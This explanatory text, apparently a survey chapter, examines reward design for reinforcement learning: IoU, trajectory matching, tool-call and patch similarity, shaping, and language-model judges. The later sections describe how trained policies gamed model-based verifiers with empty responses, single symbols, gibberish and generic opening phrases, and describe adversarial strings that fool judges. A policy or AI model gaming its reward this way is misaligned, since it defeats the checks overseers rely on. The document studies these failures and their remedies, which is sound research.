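A policy can get a high IoU even when it finds the wrong object. Suppose the task is to find a coat whose true box is 10 × 10, and the policy marks the person wearing it, whose 10 × 15 box contains the coat's box. The IoU is 100/150 ≈ 0.67, the same as for a 10 × 10 box shifted 2 units to one side of the true one. Both responses get the same reward, whether the reward is the raw IoU or a pass at a threshold of 0.5, although only the second identified the coat.

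The label may also be wrong. If an annotator draws a 10 × 10 box 2 units too far to the right, a perfect prediction scores 0.67, while one that reproduces the mistake scores 1. The policy can learn to reproduce consistent mistakes, such as always including a dog's shadow, but not random ones.

An error of a given size lowers IoU more for small objects. A sideways shift of 2 pixels gives an IoU of 0.96 for a box 100 pixels wide, 0.67 for one 10 pixels wide and 0.33 for one 4 pixels wide. A fixed threshold that is lenient for a bus can therefore be unreasonably strict for a distant traffic light. In Shen and colleagues' evaluation, the part that tested colours contained many small objects. Their trained 3-billion-parameter model scored 4.5 on it, up from 2.9 before training, while OmDet, a specialised detector, scored 22.9. The model was already weak on this part before training, so the scores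 don't show that the IoU reward caused the weakness.

IoU also does not measure how the policy reached its answer. Dukre and colleagues found that the explanation affects the result, since the average IoU fell by 12.2 points when they replaced the model's own explanation with one from a different task. Yet the reward depends only on the box and the format. A medical expert reviewed 2,000 of the explanations used for supervised training and found reasoning errors in 35. All 35 came with a correct box, so an IoU reward would have given them full marks. The rate could be very different for a policy in training, because the model that wrote these explanations had been given the correct box.

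Finally, the box is often only a step towards another task. *Mind to Hand* (2025) describes a robot model that can locate objects as part of its reasoning before it acts, but a box around a mug doesn't show the robot where to grip it. IoU can also rank boxes in the wrong order for the later task. Suppose a system has to crop a photograph to a number plate and read it. A crop that cuts off the last tenth of the plate has an IoU of 0.9 but may lose a digit, while one that contains the whole plate but has twice its area has an IoU of only 0.5.

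If the later task has an answer that a program can check, the designer can reward that answer. Liu and colleagues did this in *Visual-RFT++* for questions about rotated, blurred or otherwise distorted images, which the policy could repair or crop by writing code. The reward compared the words of the final answer with the key and did not check crops against labelled regions. Training with this reward and a format reward raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score from 32.1 to only 35.6. The score reached 50.7 when the researchers also gave a fixed reward for writing code at the intermediate steps, regardless of what the code did.

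## When is matching a reference trajectory a fair substitute for success?

Many tasks call for a sequence, such as the path of a robot's hand, the route of a car or a series of calls to software tools. The most direct way to reward a response is to carry out the sequence and check the result, but a real robot is too slow for the millions of attempts that training may need, and a real car is too dangerous. Designers therefore often use trajectory matching, which means storing one successful attempt, the reference, and rewarding a response for being close to it. This is a fair substitute for success only if sequences closer to the reference are also more likely to succeed.

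### Measuring the distance between two paths

Suppose a robot's hand has to move from (0,0) to (4,0). The reference path goes through (0,0), (1,1), (2,1), (3,1) and (4,0), and the policy proposes the straight path through (0,0), (1,0), (2,0), (3,0) and (4,0).

Average displacement error (ADE) is the mean distance between the two trajectories' points at the same moment. Here the distances are 0, 1, 1, 1 and 0, so the ADE is 3/5 = 0.6. Final displacement error (FDE) is the distance between the two trajectories' final points, which is 0. Root mean square error (RMSE) is the square root of the mean squared distance, so large deviations count for more. Here it is √(3/5) ≈ 0.77.

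Other measures can compare paths with different numbers of points. The Hausdorff distance, which is 1 here, is the largest distance from any point on either path to the nearest point on the other. It ignores order, so a path that visits the reference points backwards has a Hausdorff distance of 0, even though a robot following it might push a drawer shut instead of pulling it open.

The discrete Fréchet distance takes order into account. Imagine a person walking along one path and a dog along the other, both free to pause but not to turn back. The distance is the length of the shortest leash that lets them both reach the end, which is again 1 here. Dynamic time warping (DTW) allows the same pauses but adds up the distances between them at each step instead of taking the largest, which gives 3.

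If the hand waits for a second and then follows the reference exactly, the Fréchet and DTW distances are both 0, but the ADE is not. The delay is harmless for a robot wiping a table, but it could cause a collision for a car crossing a junction.

### Rewarding the path of a robot's hand

Song, Ouyang and colleagues (2025), in *ManipLVM-R1*, divided robot manipulation into finding the region to grasp and predicting the path of the hand, and trained a separate model for each. The grasping reward is a format reward plus the IoU with a labelled region. The path reward is

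$$R = R_{\text{format}} + R_{\text{Fréchet}} + R_{\text{Hausdorff}} + R_{\text{RMSE}} + e^{-k\,\lVert \hat p_{\text{end}} - p_{\text{end}}\rVert^2}$$

The three middle terms convert each distance into a score between 0 and 1. The last term rewards a path that ends near the reference's final point, and $k$ sets how quickly this reward falls with distance. The paths are drawn on the camera image, with coordinates from 0 to 1,000.

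| Model | IoU of the grasping region (%) | Average path error |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 3 billion parameters, untrained | 6.2 | 175.4 |
| The same model, supervised training on all the data | 12.7 | 126.8 |
| The same model, reinforcement learning on half the data | 31.0 | 110.9 |
| Qwen, 32 billion parameters, untrained | 7.4 | 107.9 |

On paths from a different dataset, the error was 132.0 after reinforcement learning and 179.5 after supervised training, so the advantage wasn't limited to familiar scenes. But the path error is the average of the same three distances used in the reward, and no robot carried out the paths. The results show that the policy learned to match references, but not that it would complete more tasks.

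Song and colleagues' comparison of rewards has the same problem. The combination in the formula did best and a reward based on DTW and the final point did worst, but they scored the models by the same distances that the winning combination uses.

*Mind to Hand* (December 2025), from the robotics company Astribot, does use DTW. Half of its path reward depends on the start and end points and the other half on the whole path, with coordinates scaled to run from 0 to 1:

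$$r = 0.5\,r_{\text{ends}} + 0.5\,\max(0,\ 1-\mathrm{DTW})$$

A second reward compares the robot's predicted movements with recorded ones, but only at the last moment of a segment of up to 1.33 seconds. Reinforcement learning raised the path reward from 96.2% to 99.7% of its maximum and the movement reward from 64.4% to 68.8%. The developers judged this stage mainly by the rewards, so these gains are also weak evidence of greater success. They also created training examples by changing the instructions, for instance by naming a different object, but couldn't use path rewards for these because nobody had recorded a path for the new instruction.

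*NebulaVLA* (Zhao, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses this path reward for image coordinates and adds one for the hand's position in space, orientation and gesture. The new reward covers only two to four points over the next one or two seconds because sensible actions vary more further ahead, which is a good reason to keep references short. But the formula, as written, gives equal weight to an error of one centimetre, an error of one degree and a wrong gesture, so letting go instead of grasping is penalised no more than being a centimetre away.

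Unlike the other two projects, Zhao and colleagues measured how the reinforcement learning stage affected task success. On LIBERO-Plus, a simulated benchmark with 10,030 tasks, success rose from 83.0% without the stage to 85.5% with it. A version trained without either this stage or the preceding supervised stage scored 83.8%, so the two together added only 1.7 points. The reinforcement learning stage trained five skills with several rewards, so we don't know how much of the gain came from path matching.

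### When a crash earns more than a safe path

If there is a post at (2,0), the reference passes it on the left at a distance of 1, and the straight path runs into it. A third path, through (0,0), (1,−1), (2,−1), (3,−1) and (4,0), passes the post safely on the right.

| Distance from the reference | Straight path, hits the post | Path on the right, misses the post |
|---|---|---|
| ADE | 0.6 | 1.2 |
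| FDE | 0 | 0 |
| RMSE | 0.77 | 1.55 |
| Hausdorff | 1 | 2 |
| Discrete Fréchet | 1 | 2 |
| DTW | 3 | 6 |

FDE is the same for both paths, and every other distance is smaller for the one that crashes. Adding several distances together, as *ManipLVM-R1* does, therefore doesn't help. If a GRPO group contains four of each path, the crashes get an advantage of +1 and the safe paths get −1.

A policy that learns to copy the reference exactly still gets the highest reward and avoids the post. But suppose people passed on the left in half the recordings and on the right in the other half, and nothing in the scene shows which way they went. Beside the post, a policy that always goes left is at distance 0 from half the references and 2 from the rest, an average of 1. A policy that always goes straight hits the post, but it is at distance 1 from every reference, so the two policies get the same reward.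 If the reward uses squared distance, the average is 2 for going left and 1 for going straight, so the policy that crashes every time gets a higher reward than one that always chooses the same side.

### Repairing the comparison

A designer can store both safe paths and compare each response with the nearer one. The left and right paths then both get full reward, while the straight path is still a distance of 1 from both. *The Road Ahead in Autonomous Driving* (2026) likewise evaluates driving by the best match among at least three reference manoeuvres per scene. As with answer keys, someone has to think of the acceptable alternatives in advance.

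Another remedy is to score only the points that matter. If only the start and end count, the reward no longer penalises the path on the right, but it doesn't penalise the crash either. Scoring only the final point also fails for a task with several steps. If a robot has to open a cupboard and put a cup inside, a reward for approaching the final position encourages it to move the cup straight into the closed door. *ReinboT* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) therefore divides recorded tasks at moments when the robot's joints have almost stopped or its gripper opens or closes, and uses these moments as intermediate goals. For placing objects, *Mind to Hand* rewards any predicted point inside a labelled region, which allows many equally good positions.

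A simulator can replace the comparison with a reference path. It moves the hand along the proposed path, and the verifier gives 1 if the hand arrives without a collision and 0 otherwise, so both safe paths earn 1 and the crash earns 0. But if an untrained policy crashes every time, GRPO gets no signal, whereas a distance reward would still rank its attempts. The simulator must also be accurate enough that paths that work in simulation also work on the robot.

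A designer can run the simulations before training. *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* (2026) notes that a driving log records the outcome of only one path, so the alternatives have no scores. Its method generates alternatives for each recorded scene, scores them with an evaluator, and trains a model to choose among 64 candidates.

### How well does displacement predict driving?

An open-loop test compares the path a driving system predicts with the one a person drove. A closed-loop test measures how well the system drives a simulated car, where it has to deal with the consequences of its earlier errors. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) also calculates average displacement error (ADE), the average distance from the human's path, in closed loop, but treats it as a measure of similarity to human driving, not accuracy.

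*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares published displacement errors with simulated driving scores for seven systems. If smaller errors always went with better driving, the rank correlation would be −1. The paper reports −0.36, although the seven pairs of numbers it lists give −0.14. Neither value differs reliably from zero, but seven systems are too few to rule out a strong relationship. UniAD had the smallest error but the second-lowest driving score, 37.7. Hydra-NeXt had an error about a quarter larger and the highest score, 65.9. The paper also cites an earlier study in which a small network achieved state-of-the-art displacement scores using only the car's own speed and acceleration, without information about the road.

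The PDM score, an alternative open-loop measure, checks what would happen on the predicted path over four seconds while the other vehicles repeat their recorded movements:

$$\text{PDM} = \text{no collision} \times \text{on the road} \times \frac{5\,\text{time to collision} + 2\,\text{comfort} + 5\,\text{progress}}{12}$$

Because the first two terms multiply the rest, a path that hits the post can score 0 however close it is to the human's. Across eight systems, the rank correlation between the PDM score and simulated driving was 0.90. The set of systems and the simulator's scoring rules both differed from those in the earlier seven-system comparison, so the two correlations aren't directly comparable. The PDM score is also biased. SafeDrive ranked third on it but fifth in closed-loop simulation. The researchers attribute this to overly cautious driving, which the simulator penalised as too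 slow.

Displacement error can mislead even when we compare versions of a single system. In *ContinualDrive*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) retrained a planner called PlanTF in 12 ways. Its displacement error improved in 6 of the 12 runs, but its closed-loop driving score fell in all 12. In one run, the error fell from 3.56 to 3.37 metres while the driving score fell from 0.53 to 0.36. Displacement error was still informative. It ranked the PlanTF runs in a similar order to the driving score, and both measures showed which runs had caused another planner's performance to collapse.

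One weakness of ADE is that it treats errors in all directions alike. *ChairNav* (2026), a study of wheelchair navigation, also reports sideways error, because that determines whether the wheelchair stays on the pavement and clears obstacles.

### Three rated paths instead of one

The self-driving company Waymo combined several references with human ratings. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WOD-E2E*, describe a dataset of rare driving situations in which trained raters scored three paths per scene from 0 to 10 for safety, legality and other qualities. If a prediction is close enough to a rated path, it gets that path's rating $s$. Further away, the score falls tenfold for each additional threshold distance:

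$$s \times 0.1^{\max(m-1,\ 0)}$$

Here $m$ is the larger of two ratios, the sideways error divided by its threshold and the lengthwise error divided by its threshold. The verifier computes a score for each of the three paths and keeps the highest. It then averages the scores at 3 and 5 seconds and raises any result below 4 to 4.

At about 40 km/h or more, the thresholds at 3 seconds are 1 metre sideways and 4 metres lengthwise. A prediction 1 metre to the side of a path rated 10 scores the full 10 at that moment, while one 1.5 metres to the side scores 10 × 0.1^0.5 ≈ 3.2, unless it scores higher against another path. If the distances in the post example were in metres, the crash would get full marks. Adding a path rated 0 that goes through the post wouldn't change this, because only the best match counts.

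The rater score agrees only mildly with average displacement error (ADE) across 19 submitted systems. In results from *HERMES* (2026), Dream-VLA has a better rater score than OpenEMMA (7.17 against 6.32), although its displacement error over three seconds is about 50% larger.

Two of the systems that Xu and colleagues discuss used GRPO with different rewards. AutoVLA trained on ADE and reached a rater score of 7.56, while Poutine trained on the rater score and reached 7.99. Reinforcement learning helped both systems, but it helped Poutine considerably more. We would expect this because Poutine trained on the same metric used to evaluate it, and the systems also differed in their training data. HMVLM scored 7.74 without reinforcement learning, so the reward clearly wasn't the only thing that affected the scores.

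### Matching tool calls or checking the final state

A designer can also store a reference sequence for an agent that uses software tools. Suppose a customer asks a shop's agent to change the delivery address on order 7 and cancel order 9. Neither action depends on the other, but the reference changes the address first.

| Calls the agent makes | Reference calls matched by position | Reference calls matched in any order | Final database correct |
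|---|---|---|---|
| Change order 7, cancel order 9 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | Yes |
| Cancel order 9, change order 7 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 | Yes |
| Look up order 7, change order 7, cancel order 9 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 | Yes |
| Change order 7, cancel order 9, cancel order 8 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | No |

Matching by position gives no credit to the second and third agents, although both did what the customer asked. Ignoring the sequence of calls fixes this but is wrong when one call depends on another, as when an agent must move money into an account before paying a bill from it. Both kinds of matching give full marks to the last agent, which also cancelled somebody else's order. Penalising extra calls would also penalise the harmless lookup.

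Checking the final state gets all four cases right, provided the verifier examines the whole database and not just orders 7 and 9. When the task is to find information, the correct final state is the same as the initial one, so the verifier must also check the answer, or an agent that does nothing will pass. Some requirements, such as getting confirmation before a refund or not reading private records, may leave no trace in the database. For these, the verifier has to examine the calls or the conversation, but it can check the requirement itself without comparing the whole sequence to a reference.

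### Similarity to a reference patch

For a software repair, running tests is the equivalent of checking the final state. Many projects are hard to set up and run automatically, so *SWE-RL* (Wei, Duchenne and colleagues, 2025) instead rewards similarity to the patch that the project's developers accepted. A response in the wrong format gets −1. Any other response gets a score from 0 to 1 from a Python function that doubles the number of matching elements in the two patches and divides by their combined length.

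Suppose the correct line is `if x >= 0:`. The wrong line `if x <= 0:` differs by one character and scores 18/20 = 0.90 in a character-by-character comparison. The line `if not x < 0:` means the same as the correct one for ordinary numbers but scores only 16/23 ≈ 0.70. As with the post, the wrong answer scores higher than a correct alternative. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their reward may discourage the policy from exploring different patches that work equally well.

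The training still improved a 70-billion-parameter Llama model's ability to repair software. The model was tested on SWE-bench Verified, which measures success with tests that are independent of the reward. Given the relevant files and one attempt per problem, the trained model repaired 34.8% of the problems, compared with 29.6% for the version with supervised training and 5.4% for the untrained model. Much of the gain over the untrained model came from formatting, since that model used the correct format only 12.2% of the time. With 500 attempts per problem and tests to choose among them, the trained model reached 41.0%.

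Wei and colleagues also tried rewarding only exact copies of the reference patch. The average reward stayed near zero throughout training, and the resulting model was worse at repairs. Rewarding partial similarity was therefore useful despite its errors, probably because many repairs are small and a patch that changes the right lines is more likely to be correct than one that doesn't.

### Intermediate rewards that keep the best policy the same

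Sometimes a program can check the outcome, but successes are too rare for the policy to learn from them alone. In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed how to add intermediate rewards without changing which policy is best. Their method, potential-based shaping, assigns a number $\Phi(s)$, called a potential, to every state $s$. When the agent moves from state $s$ to state $s'$, it gets the additional reward

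$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which sets how much future rewards count. With $\gamma = 1$, the agent gains whenever the potential rises and loses the same amount when it falls back. All the intermediate values cancel, leaving the final potential minus the initial one. If the potential is 0 whenever an attempt ends, the total is $-\Phi(s_0)$, where $s_0$ is the starting state. Every attempt from the same start gets the same addition, so the ranking of policies doesn't change. Discounting gives the same result.

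In the post example, suppose the potential is the negative of the hand's distance from the reference at the same moment. On the right-hand path, the hand loses 2 when it leaves the reference and gains 2 when it returns. On the straight path, it loses 1 and regains 1 when the attempt ends, even if it ends at the post. These rewards total 0 on both paths, so an outcome reward of 1 for arriving safely determines which path scores higher.

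An ordinary distance reward doesn't cancel in this way. If the designer subtracts the distance at every point and adds the same outcome reward, the safe path gets 1 − 6 = −5. The straight path gets −3 if we count all five points, and its penalty is even smaller if the attempt stops at the post. A larger outcome reward would make the safe path score higher here, but a wider detour would need an even larger one.

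Rewarding only progress is no safer. Ng and colleagues describe a simulated bicycle whose controller received a reward for moving towards the goal but no penalty for moving away, so it learned to ride in circles. A potential-based reward using distance from the goal would have subtracted on each retreat what it had added on the approach.

The guarantee covers only the best policy, which training may not find. Shaping can also help only if the algorithm gives credit to individual steps. With basic GRPO, if all the attempts in a group start from the same state, shaping adds the same amount to each total reward, and subtracting the group's mean removes it. Shaping can't replace the outcome check either, because without an outcome reward every policy would get the same total.

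## Can a model judge what rules cannot compare?

Suppose a question asks for an angle, the key is π/4 and the response is 45°. The two are equal, but a rule-based checker rejects the response unless someone has written a rule for converting degrees to radians. A language model that reads the question, the key and the response can recognise that the angles are the same. It can also compare answers written in ordinary words and look for errors in a proof. But model-based verifiers sometimes accept responses that contain no answer, and a policy can learn to write such responses.

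### Kinds of judge

The simplest judge is a general-purpose model prompted to decide whether a response agrees with the answer key. Developers can also fine-tune a model to judge, using responses already labelled right or wrong. Either kind may reason before giving a verdict. A reward model instead returns a score, usually without an answer key, and a process reward model returns a score for each step of the reasoning.

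*VerifyBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared judges on 3,989 difficult questions in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology. A reasoning model answered each question, and human annotators marked 45% of the answers correct. The trained verifier xVerify-9B-C, which gives its verdict immediately, agreed with the annotators on 91.0% of the answers. Qwen3-14B, a general model that reasons before giving its verdict, agreed on 91.1% when it could write up to 4,000 tokens, but never reached a verdict when limited to 8.

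Models with similar overall accuracy can differ in how strictly they judge answers. In mathematics, when models had to reply within 8 tokens, the four xVerify models recognised only 54–65% of the correct answers, while the general model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct recognised 92%. Qwen's overall accuracy was still lower (78%, compared with 80–83%) because it accepted many more wrong answers.

### Consulting a model only after a rule rejects

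*Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested both types of verifier on responses to problems from four mathematics datasets. GPT-4o labelled the responses, and its labels agreed closely with those of two people who checked 200 responses. On responses from a strong reasoning model, three widely used rule-based checkers all had an average precision (the share of accepted responses that are correct) above 99%. Average recall (the share of correct responses that are accepted) was 86% for the checker in the verl training library and 92–93% for the other two, one of which was Math-Verify.

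Huang and colleagues therefore used a language model as TinyV does, to recheck only the answers that the rule-based checker, here Math-Verify, had rejected. The table gives averages over the four datasets for two judges with 1.5 billion parameters: a DeepSeek reasoning model and a version of it that the researchers fine-tuned for verification.

| Verifier | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify alone | 99.5% | 92.9% |
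| Untrained judge alone | 97.5% | 76.1% |
| Math-Verify, then untrained judge | 98.0% | 95.7% |
| Trained judge alone | 97.9% | 90.6% |
| Math-Verify, then trained judge | 98.1% | 96.8% |

The untrained judge had low recall on its own because it overthought simple cases, which Math-Verify handles well. The combination has high precision because the model overturns few of Math-Verify's rejections. When the untrained judge did overturn one, it was right only 68% of the time.

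The researchers then trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen policy with GRPO. Under a rule-based grader, its best average score on six mathematics benchmarks was 55.1% with Math-Verify as the only verifier and 58.3% with the untrained judge as a second check. When GPT-4o graded the same benchmarks, the scores were 58.4% and 60.4%, so the gain fell from 3.2 points to 2.0. Gupta and Joshi report the study's gain as 2.3 points, with 25.7% more training time.

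### The more accurate verifier that failed

Huang and colleagues fine-tuned the judge on about 20,000 of the original model's own verdicts, keeping those that agreed with GPT-4o. The result looked like an improvement, with precision rising from 68% to 73% and recall from 49% to 62% on the responses that Math-Verify rejected.

In reinforcement learning, however, the reward jumped after about 450 iterations. To check whether the policy had improved, the researchers had GPT-4o mark responses to 1,000 training questions at each saved checkpoint. GPT-4o's marks did not rise with the reward. The policy's benchmark accuracy fell, and training eventually collapsed. In the run with the untrained judge, the reward stayed close to GPT-4o's marks.

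The policy had learned to answer with a single symbol or a long string of gibberish. In one case, the reference answer was 0.3 and the policy's entire response was an opening bracket. The verifier's written reasoning treated the bracket as a set containing 0.3 and concluded that the set was equivalent to the number.

Accuracy on fixed data didn't predict this because the data contained only genuine attempts at the problems. Suppose a verifier is 99% accurate on genuine attempts but accepts every response that consists of one symbol. If the policy learns to write only single symbols, the verifier's accuracy on the policy's responses falls to zero. The fine-tuning data also came from a capable model's attempts, so it contained little nonsense for the verifier to learn to reject. Running the rule first doesn't help, because every response it rejects then goes to the model.

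Huang and colleagues tested both judges with nonsense responses to 471 problems. Responses made of empty or meaningless symbols fooled the untrained judge 23.6% of the time and the trained one 29.5%, while gibberish fooled them 20.8% and 10.6% of the time, respectively. These results did not show which judge a policy would exploit during training, because both were vulnerable. Only one policy exploited the weakness, but the paper shows one training run for each verifier, so chance may have played a part.

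Two xVerify models, which give a verdict without reasoning, were much harder to fool. None of the six main classes of attack succeeded more than 1.1% of the time. Attacks that insert a false claim of correctness work better on judges that reason, probably because the claim can steer the reasoning. But resistance to attack doesn't guarantee a large gain in training. Gupta and Joshi cite a comparison in which training with xVerify improved a policy by only 0.8 points more than training with Math-Verify.

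### Responses with almost no content

Larger judges have the same weakness. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes how it was discovered when a training run with a 72-billion-parameter Qwen judge collapsed. The policy's responses had shrunk to fewer than 30 tokens, and according to Gupta and Joshi, 94% of them were the same generic opening phrase.

Zhao and colleagues then tested judges on ten responses. Some were blank or a single punctuation mark, and the others were short phrases that announce a solution without giving one. The judges always had the answer key. The table shows how often they accepted these responses across five sets of questions. The last column gives their accuracy on ordinary responses from a benchmark by Yan and colleagues that is also called VerifyBench.

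| Judge | Average false positive rate | Highest rate | Accuracy on ordinary responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% | 92.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% | 94.3% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | 94.2% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% | 95.0% |
| General-Verifier (trained) | 9.7% | 87.0% | 67.7% |
| OpenAI o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% | 95.7% |
| Multi-sub RM (trained) | 1.1% | 11.5% | 95.0% |
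| Master-RM-7B (trained to resist) | 0.1% | 2.9% | 94.5% |

Qwen2.5-72B and Master-RM-7B are almost equally accurate on ordinary responses, but Qwen2.5-72B accepts two thirds of the near-empty ones and Master-RM-7B almost none.

One possible explanation is that a judge solves the question itself, finds that its solution matches the key, and answers yes without properly reading the response. If so, hiding the question from the judge should lower the false positive rate, and in mathematics it did. Qwen2.5-72B's average rate fell from 87.6% to 0.0% on grade-school problems and from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH. On a set of general reasoning questions, it fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%. Hiding the question also has a drawback, since some answers, such as (1, 2), make sense only in context.

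Asking the judge to reason first and taking the majority of five verdicts did not work reliably. It lowered the average rate for Qwen2.5-72B from 66.8% to 50.9% but raised it for the 7-billion-parameter version from 12.6% to 40.4%.

### Training a judge to reject them

Zhao and colleagues trained Master-RM on 160,000 labelled responses plus 20,000 examples that contained only the first sentence of a solution, typically a restatement of the task, and were all labelled incorrect. They trained Multi-sub RM from the same base model on only the original 160,000. Its average false positive rate was 1.1%, compared with 12.6% for the base model, so most of the improvement came from ordinary training in verification. The extra examples mattered more for the worst-case rate, which was 11.5% for Multi-sub RM and 2.9% for Master-RM.

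Gupta and Joshi point out that nobody has tested this remedy in reinforcement learning. Li, Wu and Liu (2025) tested a similar remedy there in *AdvJudge-Zero*. They searched for short, natural-looking text that made judges accept wrong responses, then fine-tuned a 30-billion-parameter Qwen judge on 10,000 examples. The judge had to accept half of the examples and reject the rest. The examples to reject included the discovered text and realistic wrong answers. They then trained a small Qwen policy on 500 MATH problems, with ten runs against each version of the judge and 8,000 responses per run.

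| Result on MATH | Original judge | Hardened judge |
|---|---|---|
| Average false positives per run | 655 | 42 |
| Runs with at least 200 false positives | 5 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Share of accepted responses that were correct | 52.5% | 87.9% |

A few very bad runs raised the first average. Gupta and Joshi report medians of 168 and 40. On grade-school problems, hardening reduced the number of runs with at least 200 false positives from three to none.

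Across both sets of problems, 88% of the original judge's false positives were empty responses. Hardening almost eliminated these, although Li and colleagues had not specifically targeted them, so the judge had learned more than to reject particular strings. Even so, two of the ten hardened runs on MATH ended with very short responses.

The policy had half a billion parameters and could solve few of the problems. With a 7-billion-parameter policy, three runs against the original judge produced 96, 164 and 191 false positives, so hardening the judge may help less with stronger policies.

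The variety of the examples can matter more than their number. For Omni-Judge, another trained verifier, the researchers found 265 strings, but most fell into two classes, short symbols and imitations of the formatting that separates turns in a chat. Fine-tuning on them in those proportions left the false positive rate on unfamiliar strings at about 32%. Giving each of nine classes equal weight reduced it to 10%. Gupta and Joshi note that a fresh search still found strings that the hardened judges accepted 8.75–31% of the time.

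General-Verifier is another case where a fixed test missed a failure that appeared in training. When Li and colleagues tested it with the discovered strings, it accepted fewer than 4% of wrong responses, but all five training runs that used it as the reward collapsed. The policy had learned to write unfinished solutions without an answer, and General-Verifier generated an answer for them and marked it correct.

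### Ranking responses without overriding the rule

Even with a second yes-or-no verdict, GRPO learns nothing from a question when all the responses get the same verdict. A reward model could rank them, but it is a poor replacement for the rule. In *Hybrid Reinforcement*, Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) tested one on 750 responses to mathematics questions whose answers are hard to check. When a score of at least 1 counted as acceptance, it accepted 91.7% of correct responses and 46.4% of wrong ones. With a threshold of 7, it accepted 62.4% of correct responses and 18.1% of wrong ones. The best rule-based checker accepted 68.4% of correct responses and no wrong ones.

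Their method, HERO, uses the score only to rank responses that received the same verdict from the rule. It first rescales the reward model's score $s$ within the accepted or rejected responses to a question:

$$u=\frac{s-s_{\min}}{s_{\max}-s_{\min}}$$

A rejected response then gets the reward $-\alpha+2\alpha u$, and an accepted one gets $1-\beta+2\beta u$. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 0.05, rejected responses get between −0.05 and 0.05, and accepted ones get between 0.95 and 1.05.

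| Rule's verdict | Reward model's score | HERO's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 3 | 1.05 |
| Accepted | 1 | 0.95 |
| Rejected | 6 | 0.05 |
| Rejected | 2 | −0.05 |

The third response has the highest score but gets much less reward than either accepted response. The reward ranges for accepted and rejected responses can't overlap as long as $\alpha+\beta$ is below 1, so HERO can't correct the rule when it wrongly rejects a response. If the third response is a correct answer in unusual notation, it still gets less reward than every accepted response, whereas a model consulted after the rejection could have given it full reward.

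The narrow ranges offer less protection when the rule rejects every response to a question. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which turns small differences in the reward model's scores into full-size advantages, as it does with boxes of nearly equal overlap. What the policy learns from that question then depends only on the reward model.

HERO also multiplies the rewards for each question by a weight between 0.5 and 2, which is larger when the reward model's scores vary more. The same division would cancel this weight, yet Tao and colleagues report that weighting raised accuracy on hard-to-check questions from 69.4% to 73.2%. Either their version of GRPO omits the division, or the difference has another cause, such as chance.

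They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on 2,000 problems with either easy-to-check or hard-to-check answers. The table compares the resulting accuracy.

| Training problems and test | Rule only | Reward model only | HERO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to check, average of four standard benchmarks | 58.3% | 56.4% | 62.0% |
| Easy to check, HardVerify-Math | 61.0% | 57.2% | 73.2% |
| Hard to check, average of four standard benchmarks | 47.4% | 55.1% | 56.8% |
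| Hard to check, HardVerify-Math | 58.4% | 59.2% | 59.0% |

HERO helped most when the rule was reliable. On hard-to-check problems, the rule rejected most responses, and HERO did little better than the reward model alone. Ranking the rejected responses contributed more than ranking the accepted ones. With easy-to-check training problems, ranking only the rejected responses gave 68.4% on HardVerify-Math, compared with 65.2% for ranking only the accepted ones. With another base model, HERO scored 3.2 points below the rule alone on HardVerify-Math but beat it on the other five benchmarks.

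### Judging single steps

All these verifiers can reward a correct answer the policy reached through mistakes that cancel out. A process reward model could penalise each mistake, but it needs labels for the steps. Gupta and Joshi report that about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, a well-known dataset of step labels, are wrong.

Policies can also exploit these judges. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, rephrasing a policy's responses removed 43% of the reward it had gained in training, which means that much of the gain came from wording rather than logic. In another, when a step-level judge scored whole responses, a small model's accuracy on grade-school problems fell from 71% to 31%. The researchers avoided this by consulting the judge only when every response in a group had failed the ordinary check.

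### Proofs in ordinary language

If the task is to prove that √2 is irrational, a response can't be graded by its last line, because the question already contains the conclusion. Lean can check a formal proof, but for a proof in ordinary language the judge has to read the whole argument.

*AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) collected 888 model-written proofs for problems from undergraduate courses and doctoral exams. Experts marked each proof valid or invalid and separated fatal errors from slips that are easy to fix. The table shows how well models available in July 2026 judged the proofs. The last column counts a rejection only if the model's explanation also agreed with the experts'.

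| Judge | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Invalid proofs rejected for the right reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest reasoning setting) | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 49.0% | 39.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0% |

If a policy wrote 100 proofs and 20 were valid, Claude Opus 4.8, at its rates in the table, would accept about 19 valid proofs and 50 invalid ones, so 72% of the reward would go to invalid proofs. With GPT-5.5, the share would be 57%. Both models would probably judge ordinary proofs more accurately, because Kong and colleagues chose proofs on which a judge's repeated verdicts had differed.

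GPT-5.5 wrongly accepted 112 proofs. In 74 of them it missed faulty reasoning, such as an unjustified leap, and in 25 it missed a structural fault, such as an incomplete argument. It also rejected 95 valid proofs, almost always because it was too strict, for instance about steps that mathematicians conventionally leave out. On 31 problems where the researchers could compare proof writing with proof judging, models that wrote better proofs also tended to reject more invalid proofs, but they accepted fewer valid ones.

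Kong and colleagues also trained their own verifier, starting from a 35-billion-parameter model. Basing the reward on the verdict alone would be risky, because a verifier can correctly reject an invalid proof while objecting to a valid step. They therefore added a meta-verifier, a second model that sets the reward by comparing the verifier's analysis with an expert's.

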